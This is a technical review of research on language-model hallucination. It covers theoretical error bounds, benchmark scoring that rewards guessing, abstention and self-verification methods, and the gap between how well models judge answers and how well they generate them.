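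*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can also depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. This may help explain why Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions.

The much higher correlation in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) is not evidence on the same point, because it does not involve the probability of generating a statement. When models rated general statements, the ratings they wrote correlated at 0.77 to 0.99 with the ratings their probabilities favoured. Both ratings come from asking the model to rate the statement, so the result shows that a written verdict mostly reflects the probabilities behind it.

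### A test that could settle it

None of these experiments applied the theorem's cut-off to factual answers. A new experiment could do so using invented people with birthdays in a fixed format, so that the researchers would know how often each fact appeared in training and could count every possible error. The model would also need some practice with yes-or-no questions about people outside the test. For each of 1,000 test people, the researchers would record the probability that the model generates each of the 365 dates and the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether that date is correct. That takes 365,000 short questions, which is manageable for a small model.

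They could then compute the IIV error of both classifiers, first with uniformly random wrong dates and then with the wrong dates the model tends to generate. They should report the correlation separately for correct and wrong dates, so that the classifiers don't appear to agree merely because both are accurate. They should also try several wordings of the question. Repeating the test before and after post-training, and measuring $\delta$ each time, would show whether the two judgements agree less as calibration worsens.

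Correlation alone would not show whether the verdicts depend on the generator's probabilities, so the researchers should also change those probabilities. They could repeat some of the biographies late in training, as Miao and Kearns did, and train a twin model without the repetition. Suppose this raises the probability of generating a person's correct birthday from 40 to 80 percent. If the probability of "yes" rises by a similar amount in that model but not in its twin, a judge's mistakes would be reasonable evidence about the IIV error in the theorem. If the probability of "yes" barely changes, researchers would have to measure the IIV error from the generator's probabilities, however well the model judges.

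## Whether the model must answer broadly or may stay silent

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's error-free generator are compatible because the lower bound assumes calibration to the full range of real text, while generation in the limit requires only new, valid strings. Those strings can all come from a small part of the valid set.

### Avoiding errors by leaving things out

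Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never errs. It has a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8. It outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

It avoids the lower bound in much the same way as a model that always declines to answer. Suppose the database covers 70 percent of the birthday questions people ask, and the training text always gives the date. The IIV error is then 15 percent, and the miscalibration term $\delta$ is 0.3, which cancels the doubled IIV error. In this example, $\delta$ is the share of questions that the model declines to answer but that are answered in the training text.

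A model that recites training passages avoids the limit in the same way. If the training data missed 20 percent of the distribution of facts, only 80 percent of fresh text would match a passage the model can recite, so $\delta$ would be about 0.2. But this model would fail Kleinberg and Mullainathan's test because it never produces anything new.

The preprint concludes that models which do not err "must not be calibrated". This is slightly too strong, because a model that exactly matched the distribution of real text would be calibrated and make no errors. The preprint mentions such a model but notes that training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The conclusion does hold when the data leave the classifier with substantial error.

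### How much a generator can cover

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could stop making errors without narrowing its output. To answer this, Kalavasis and colleagues consider the generator's range, the set of all strings it could produce after a given number of examples. A generator has exact breadth if its range eventually consists of exactly the valid strings it has not yet seen.

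Their first result covers generators for which a program can compute whether the generator could output a given string. Models that write one token at a time qualify, because the program can feed them the string and check whether any token has a probability of zero. These generators can achieve exact breadth only if identification is possible, meaning that a learner could eventually work out which candidate language is the true one.

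The reason is that a learner can use a generator with exact breadth to identify the true language $K$. The generator's range, together with the examples so far, eventually equals $K$. The learner can compare this set with each candidate on a growing number of strings and guess the first candidate on its list that matches. Every wrong candidate ahead of $K$ on the list differs from $K$ on some string, so the comparison eventually rules it out.

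Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extended the result to every generator and determined what happens under weaker requirements. In each row below, the generator must eventually make no errors.

| What the range must include | When this is possible |
|---|---|
| At least one new valid string | For every countable list of languages |
| All but finitely many valid strings | If the list meets a weaker form of Angluin's condition |
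| All but finitely many, and the range must stop changing | Only if identification is possible |
| Every valid string not yet seen | Only if identification is possible |
| Every valid string, with labelled errors to learn from | For every countable list of languages |

Approximate breadth, the second row, is easier to achieve than exact breadth. Suppose again that the valid outputs are either all the whole numbers or all but one. Identification is impossible, so exact breadth is too. But after $n$ examples, the generator can restrict its outputs to unseen numbers above $n$. Once $n$ reaches the missing number, if there is one, all of these outputs are valid, and they leave out only finitely many valid numbers.

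This generator's range never stops changing, and an adversary can force the same behaviour on any generator that achieves approximate breadth here. The adversary holds back a number that the generator can currently produce and shows the others in order. The generator must eventually drop that number in case it is the missing one. The adversary then shows it, holds back another number in the range, and repeats this forever. These endless changes matter in practice because developers eventually stop training and release a fixed model.

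For other lists, even approximate breadth is impossible. Suppose the valid outputs are either all the integers or all those from some unknown starting point upwards. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's range contains nothing below 0, which must eventually happen because 0 might be the starting point. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the range contains nothing below −1, and does the same with −2, −3 and so on. All the integers eventually appear, so all are valid, but the range repeatedly omits almost all the negative ones. Approximate breadth is also impossible for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human language.

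Labelled errors remove the obstacle. A learner that sees every string labelled as valid or invalid can use Gold's method, which is to guess the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. In the example with integers, learning that 0 is valid and −1 is invalid shows that the valid integers start at 0. The generator can then produce every valid string. Like Karbasi and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for human feedback in post-training, and their theorem also assumes that every string is labelled.

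The breadth theorems concern what a model could output, not how often it outputs it. Under these theorems, a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of a single false statement counts the same as a model that is wrong half the time. A generator can also have exact breadth while giving almost all valid strings a negligible probability. The theorems therefore do not imply that a broad model will err often. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound can imply frequent errors, because it assumes calibration.

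### Allowing some errors

Users would accept a low rate of errors in exchange for broader answers, so the tradeoff between the two is a more practical question. Kleinberg and Wei measured breadth as the share of the true language that a generator outputs over its whole run. For every countable list of languages, they found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the true language. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the generator isn't allowed to repeat examples and the adversary can use up the other half as examples. This is compatible with the impossibility results because a generator can cover half of a language over time without having a broad range at any one moment.

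Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a generator make errors forever but limit the share of steps at which it errs. A generator that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many errors, yet its long-run error rate is zero. Allowing infinitely many errors, even at a rate of zero, makes generation possible for some collections of languages for which it would otherwise be impossible. They also prove that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve.

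Allowing more errors does not necessarily increase breadth. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which an algorithm can achieve exactly that combination. No algorithm can achieve a lower error rate on that collection, even by covering almost nothing, or greater breadth, even by erring all the time. In their most extreme case, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

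These collections are all uncountable, meaning too large to arrange even in an infinite list. There are only countably many computer programs, so if each language in a collection has a program that recognises its valid strings, the collection is countable. For countable collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm reaches zero errors. The hierarchy therefore does not set a minimum error rate for language models.

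Counting errors by step can also be misleading. A generator that repeats one correct string 99 times for each new error is wrong only 1 percent of the time, but nearly all its distinct outputs are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also studied generators that are not allowed to repeat an output, and found a similar hierarchy.

### Learning with a validity oracle

Labelled errors are more useful when the learner can choose which outputs to ask about. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that sees real examples and can also submit any output to an oracle, which correctly labels it valid or invalid. For formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, a compiler could serve as the oracle. Kalai co-wrote the paper, which, like his later work, scores a generator on both validity and coverage of real text. The learner cannot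 avoid errors by staying silent, because it has to cover real text nearly as well as the best error-free model in a given family.

If the learner's final model must belong to that family, the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem, even with unlimited examples and computing time. Suppose every model in the family outputs 0 half the time and some other number the rest of the time, with a different number for each model. Real text contains only 0, and all but one of the other numbers are invalid. The learner can find the valid one only by asking about them one at a time. If it may choose a model outside the family, it can choose one that always outputs 0, which requires no questions.

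Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner allowed to choose a model outside the family needs only polynomially many questions. Their method relies on a procedure that fits a model to real examples while giving no probability to a list of known errors. This procedure may take a lot of computation. The result is encouraging for systems that attach a filter to a generator, because the combination can behave in ways that no generator of the same design could alone.

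An oracle also makes it easy to test a finished model. If 3,000 randomly drawn outputs are all valid, one can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) finds conditions under which learning takes fewer questions. One result assumes that the rule separating valid from invalid outputs belongs to a class of limited complexity, and that every model that fits the text well already produces a reasonable share of valid outputs. The number of questions is then roughly proportional to the complexity of the class divided by the permitted error rate.

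### Why models guess after post-training

Post-training can reward real models for declining to answer, which raises $\delta$ until the lower bound permits an error rate of zero. The bound then no longer explains any errors that remain.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The same holds for any answer with some chance of being right, so a model should never abstain if the only goal is a high score. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a rubric under which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

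Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. o4-mini ranks slightly higher by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

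The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose an error costs $k$ points and a model's answer has a probability $c$ of being correct. Answering earns $c - (1-c)k$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$, the test should set $k = t/(1-t)$, because $k/(1+k)$ then equals $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The preprint gives 2 points for 75 percent, but that penalty sets a threshold of about 67 percent.) Right-or-wrong scoring is the case where both $t$ and $k$ are zero.

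A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per error reverses the ranking on SimpleQA, putting GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. Both would do worse than a model that always abstains, although they might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for wrong answers, because it determines how confident a model should be before answering. A model that is 60 percent sure of an answer should give it when the threshold is 50 percent and withhold it when the threshold is 75 percent. If the instructions don't state the threshold, no single policy is best for both tests. The researchers also want developers to change the main tests instead of adding specialized ones for hallucination, which would have little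 influence if the main rankings continued to reward guessing.

The argument about incentives is sound, but the comparison on SimpleQA is weak evidence that scoring causes hallucinations, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. OpenAI also says in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, so any influence must come through what developers choose to train for.

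Even with better scoring, a model can abstain selectively only if it can judge which of its answers are wrong. In the summary's example, a model that knows no Māori can easily decline every question in Māori, but a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be in each answer.

### Comparing two answers

One simple way to make that judgement is to check whether the model gives the same answer again. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues apply this to four models and the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The model compares two of its answers and abstains if they conflict. Abstaining cannot add correct answers, so if a test measures only accuracy, a method like this cannot score higher than always giving the first answer.

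Penalties change this. Suppose a model gives the correct birthday with a probability of 60 percent and spreads the other 40 percent evenly over the 364 wrong dates. Two independent answers are both correct 36 percent of the time, but they give the same wrong date only about 0.04 percent of the time. Per 100 questions, the scores are:

| | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
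|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −300 |
| Abstains on conflict | 36 | 0.04 | 36 | 36 | 35.6 |

More generally, withholding a group of answers raises the score when the share that is correct is below the threshold $t$. In this example, the model withholds about 24 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so 37.5 percent of the withheld answers are correct. The check therefore raises the score when $t$ is above 37.5 percent and lowers it when $t$ is below that.

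The check works well here because the wrong answers vary. If the model instead splits its probability equally between the correct date and 15 June, two answers agree on the correct date a quarter of the time and on 15 June another quarter. The check then halves both errors and correct answers, so half of the remaining answers are still wrong.

### Training a model to check before it answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to run a more elaborate check while answering. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to write a first answer, ask itself a related question and answer it, and then answer the original question again. The model abstains if its two answers to the original question are inconsistent.

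The training examples came mostly from the model itself, though a stronger model wrote the related questions and judged consistency. Many examples contained wrong answers, which were needed to show the model what an inconsistency looks like. Altinisik and colleagues left them in the text but excluded them from the training loss so that the model would not learn the falsehoods. The version of the method shown below excludes everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

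They compared the results with self-consistency, which draws several answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The remainder are abstentions.

| Model | Original: correct / wrong | Self-consistency: correct / wrong | VeriFY: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 / 40.8 | 50.0 / 16.4 | 55.5 / 19.6 |
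| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 52.2 / 19.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 / 21.4 | 32.1 / 1.7 | 62.4 / 12.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1 / 42.8 | 52.7 / 22.5 | 51.7 / 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 70.9 / 7.2 |

VeriFY reduced correct answers by 1.1 to 6 percentage points and wrong answers by 5.1 to 32.4 points. With a penalty of 1 point per error, all eight models would score higher with VeriFY. Gemma-3-4B would gain 27 points per 100 questions, but Llama-3.1-8B, which already made few errors, would gain only 1.

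Whether VeriFY beats self-consistency depends on how heavily errors are penalized. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency loses 17.4 more points of correct answers than VeriFY but avoids 7.6 more points of wrong ones, so it scores higher only when the confidence threshold is above about 70 percent. Self-consistency lost especially many correct answers with the two smallest Qwen and Llama models. Altinisik and colleagues observed that these models often failed to check reliably whether their answers were consistent, so some of the lost answers reflect poor judging rather than real uncertainty.

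A model's knowledge of its own limits does not seem to transfer well to other models. The original Gemma-2-9B was correct on 77.8 percent of the questions it answered, and training on its own checks raised this to 88.2 percent. Training on checks written by Qwen2.5-7B raised it only to 79.9 percent, because Gemma then almost never abstained.

The benefit also shrank on harder questions from outside the training set. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining several facts, VeriFY raised the share of correct answers among those Gemma-2-9B gave from 44.2 to 54.3 percent, but it also made the model withhold about 18 percent of the answers it would otherwise have got right.

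## Whether models judge better than they generate

Methods such as VeriFY and self-consistency help only if a model's checks can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this ability in different ways, and two reasonable measures of the generation-verification gap can give opposite results for the same model.

### Two measures of the gap

One measure compares accuracy. Researchers ask a model some questions, then ask it to judge an equal mix of correct and wrong answers, and subtract the first accuracy from the second. The result needs a correction for luck, because a model that knows nothing still gets half its verdicts right. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses its verdicts on the rest, its judging accuracy is

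$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2A - 1.$$

On an equal mix, $2A-1$ also equals the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, so the correction still works if the model guesses "yes" more often than "no". The corrected gap is $k$ minus the generating accuracy. Davidson and colleagues correct for luck by subtracting the accuracy of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. On an equal mix, a perfect judge then scores only 0.5, so the score has to be doubled before it can be compared with generating accuracy.

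The other measure is the improvement in accuracy when a model filters its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and as a judge accepts a share $a$ of its correct answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The gain is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p,$$

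which is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. Going from 90 to 95 percent is an absolute gain of 5 points and a relative gain of 50 percent.

The measures can give different results. Suppose the model that splits its probability between the correct birthday and 15 June also accepts both dates when asked to judge them. It judges random wrong dates almost perfectly, so its corrected gap is nearly 50 points. But filtering removes none of its own errors, so the gain is zero.

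A model with a negative corrected gap can still improve its output by filtering its own answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and, as a judge, accepts 10 percent of its correct answers and none of its wrong ones. Its judging accuracy is 55 percent, which gives a corrected gap of −40 points. Filtering raises the accuracy of the answers it keeps from 50 to 100 percent, but it keeps only one answer in 20.

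### Model size and type of task

Song and colleagues measured the gain from filtering in seven families of base models, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. They got the verdicts in several ways, such as reading the probability of the word "Correct" or asking for a score out of ten with reasons.

On school mathematics, nearly every method gave the smallest models no gain. With the methods that gave stable results, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because better models have less room to improve. In one comparison using the probability of "Correct", Qwen-2 models gained 3.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 1.5 billion and 2.4 at 72 billion.

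The type of task mattered as much as size. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained a full point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

Sudoku should be a better case for filtering, because a completed grid is easy to check against the rules. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8 to 25.8 percent, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that even this simple check takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen many more worked examples of checking mathematics than of checking sudoku during training.

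### How models learn and lose facts

The trivia result shows little about how a gap might arise, because nobody knows how often each fact appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues controlled this by inventing 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and used them to train two sizes of model from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training data contained only statements, with no questions. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to produce the facts and to judge claims about them.

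All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, judging was well above chance while generating was still near zero, so lucky guesses cannot explain the whole difference. Further training usually closed the gap, but it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

When training continued on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts.

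In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. News reports often omit such corrections, so a model could learn the name of a new office-holder and still confirm the old one.

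The wrong claims used in these experiments probably made judging look easier. To test for false acceptance, Davidson and colleagues asked questions such as whether Hoibalbali, an invented drug, cures malaria. A model can reject that claim using what it has learned about malaria, without having learned what Hoibalbali does cure. Claims that mixed up two of the invented drugs would have been a harder test, but the researchers avoided them because an invented drug has no settled effect on invented diseases other than the one it was made up to cure.

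### Frontier models and lucky verdicts

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave similarly by asking them about stock-market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which the web covers to different degrees. The models could neither produce nor judge answers about the oldest and least-covered facts. With more coverage, they got better at judging answers before they got better at producing them. They never did both well on lottery numbers.

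Davidson and colleagues also compared large models with smaller ones from the same company. Developers often make the smaller ones by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one. The gap in raw accuracy was wider for the smaller models, and they conclude that distillation widens it. The last column below gives the judging accuracy expected from a model that correctly judges every fact it can generate and guesses on the rest.

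| Model | Generating accuracy | Judging accuracy | Raw gap | Judging accuracy expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 68% |

For five of the six models, the expected accuracy is within two points of the actual accuracy. Luck can therefore explain the average gap and most of its growth in smaller models, which recall fewer facts and so guess more of their verdicts. The exception is GPT 5.4 nano, which declined to answer most of the generating questions on the less-covered facts and whose verdicts were worse than chance.

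These averages can hide real gaps for particular facts. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. Its judging accuracy was 84 percent, compared with the 75 percent expected if it had guessed whenever it couldn't produce the score. After correcting for guessing, the gap between judging and generating is 18 points. Part of this gap may come from partial memories, because the wrong scores differed from the true ones by up to ten points and a model that remembered a score only roughly could still reject some of them.

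### Two people and a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues use the 2013 figures to imagine a dispute. Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a game, Alice is right, and each asks GPT 5.4 whether their own score is correct. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance of each outcome is the product of two rates:

| | Model rejects Bob's score (88%) | Model accepts Bob's score (12%) |
|---|---|---|
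| **Model accepts Alice's score (80%)** | Only Alice confirmed: 70.4% | Both confirmed: 9.6% |
| **Model rejects Alice's score (20%)** | Neither confirmed: 17.6% | Only Bob confirmed: 2.4% |

When the model confirms only one of the two people, it confirms Alice about 97 percent of the time. In more than a quarter of disputes, though, it confirms both or neither, which doesn't help resolve the dispute.

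Independence is a strong assumption, because both verdicts come from the same model and concern the same game. Suppose instead that the model judges scores perfectly for 68 percent of games and accepts any proposed score 37.5 percent of the time for the rest. The acceptance rates are still 80 and 12 percent. But the model now confirms only Alice's score in 75.5 percent of disputes and only Bob's in 7.5 percent, which is about three times Bob's rate under independence.

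Davidson and colleagues compare asking the model for the score directly to a coin flip, since the model is right half the time. This comparison slightly understates how useful generation is in this example. A wrong score from the model would rarely match Bob's, so asking directly would seldom support him either.

### Whether more reasoning closes the gap

More reasoning did not close the gap in these tests. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, its generating accuracy stayed at 45 percent and its judging accuracy rose from 73 to 75 percent. Generating accuracy also hardly changed for the Gemini models.

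Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps models a great deal in recalling facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in a context close to the original passage, and as known only if the model could also answer several differently worded questions about it. The best models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

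The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of effort. The kind of fact may also matter. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps partly because a model first recalls related facts, which lead it to the answer. Reasoning may therefore help less with a fact such as a lottery number, because few related facts lead to it. The researchers also found that when a model invents a related fact along the way, its final answer is more likely to be false.

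Calderon and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the gap between judging and generating can be real for facts. A model may know where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at that club. Models answered such reversed questions less accurately than direct ones, but were just as good at picking the right answer to them from four options. Guessing cannot explain this, since a guess is equally likely to be right in either direction. Reasoning helped especially with reversed questions, so it should narrow the gap in these cases.

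### Early evidence that models judge badly

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 seemed to show that models judge worse than they generate. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list.

This shows that the models' strengths differed from people's, but not that either model judged worse than it generated. A model can be better at judging than at generating even if the gap is smaller than it is in people. The image tests are even less direct, because one system drew the pictures and another judged them. *GENIUS* (2026) found the opposite problem in newer image models, which often understood a request when asked questions about it but failed to draw what it required.

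*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared judging and generating more directly. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. In 54 of 56 tests, covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and open-ended requests, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick from the same answers. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 93.6 percent on school mathematics with random picks and 94.3 percent with its own choices. A test with so little room for improvement could easily miss a real but modest ability to judge, and the stronger models did show small gains on nearly every task.

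### What newer models do

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine tasks. Models gained least from judging their own answers, and the newer reasoning models, such as Qwen3, gained almost nothing. One explanation is that these models already check their work while writing a solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small gap between judging and generating may therefore reflect better generation rather than worse judgment.

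Lu and colleagues pool all questions and measure the gain from filtering as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. This can overstate what filtering achieves. For example, if a model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half, and its judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, then 90 percent of the accepted answers are correct, an apparent gain of 40 points. But if the model draws new answers until the judge accepts one, it is still right on only the same half of the questions. The measure is still useful for comparing judges, because in their experiments pairs of models with higher predicted gains tended to show higher actual gains.

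Another way to test a model's judgement is to ask it to revise its own answer without outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their answers this way on reasoning tasks, and that the answers sometimes got worse (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). More recent results depend heavily on the task.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-correction brought large gains in accuracy on satisfiability problems, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97 to 100 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. This suggests that they were checking their first answers, because fresh attempts that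 ignored those answers would have lost some correct ones.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, revision looked more like answering from scratch. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11 percent correctly. When it revised, it changed about three quarters of those correct answers to wrong ones and corrected a slightly larger number of wrong answers. Its accuracy rose to 13.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase.

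Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics. The net change depends on the initial accuracy $p$, the share $r$ of wrong answers that the model fixes, and the share $h$ of correct answers that it spoils:

$$\text{change} = (1-p)\,r - p\,h.$$

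Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35 percent of its wrong mathematics answers and changed 19.1 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4 percent of its answers were correct at first. At the same two rates, a model that started at 90 percent would lose about 14 points, and one that started at about 65 percent would neither gain nor lose. For revision to help, a good model therefore has to change a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones than a poor model does.

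The low starting score may also exaggerate how well the model judged. Jiang and colleagues found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 76.9 percent on the same mathematics test. Much of the improvement that Zhang found may therefore come from giving the model a second chance at questions it could already solve.

### Facts, mathematics, code and taste

Some of the disagreement about facts comes from the choice of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues found gaps between judging and generating when they used wrong answers they had made up, while Song and colleagues found almost none when models filtered their own trivia answers. A simple explanation for the trivia result is that a model that has learned something false relies on it both to answer and to judge the answer. Davidson and colleagues instead suggest that the trivia facts were so well covered that generating had caught up with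 judging, but the Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered only 14 to 41 percent of those questions correctly.

Experiments that change only the wrong answers suggest that how well a model judges depends on how easy those answers are to rule out. When Jiang and colleagues replaced models' wrong trivia answers with the correct answers to other questions, the models became much better at choosing the right answer than at generating it. In a summarization task from West and colleagues, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

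Whether a model catches an error also depends on which model made it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. When each model judged errors from all six, the odds that it accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the error was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79 percent of the time.

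The difference between facts and mathematics is harder to attribute to the choice of wrong answers. Song and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used answers that models had produced, and found larger gains on mathematics or logic puzzles than on recalling facts. A model can check a sudoku grid against the rules even if it filled in the grid wrongly, but it can check a half-remembered date only against its own memory.

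Code should resemble mathematics when a model can trace what a program does, but these studies offer little direct evidence. The one relevant test by Jiang and colleagues concerned readability. Models preferred their revised code to the original only 53.3 percent of the time, and the revisions mostly lengthened variable names. Running a program would reveal more of its errors, but that information would come from outside the model rather than from its own judgement.

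Jiang and colleagues found that when models chose among their own open-ended answers on matters of taste, their scores changed by an average of −0.06 on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 gave the scores, so this shows only that choosing did not bring the answers closer to GPT-4's preferences. Stav and colleagues instead counted correct guesses in Codenames, a word game where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored slightly worse, while the other four models improved.

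## How far choosing among answers with an imperfect judge raises reliability

If a judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, the answers it accepts are more reliable than the generator's raw output. The improvement depends on the generator's accuracy $a$, the judge's true acceptance rate $t$, and its false acceptance rate $f$ on the generator's own errors, which are often harder to reject than random wrong answers.

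### What gets past the judge

Out of all the generator's answers, a share $ta$ is right and accepted, and a share $f(1-a)$ is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

$$\frac{f(1-a)}{ta + f(1-a)}.$$

Put another way, the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$.

Suppose $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.2, and the generator is right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 5 percent of the time on the other half. Without a judge, half its answers are wrong. If the generator tries each question once and the system withholds any answer the judge rejects, 100 questions produce 45 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 45 withheld answers. About 18.2 percent of the answers given are wrong.

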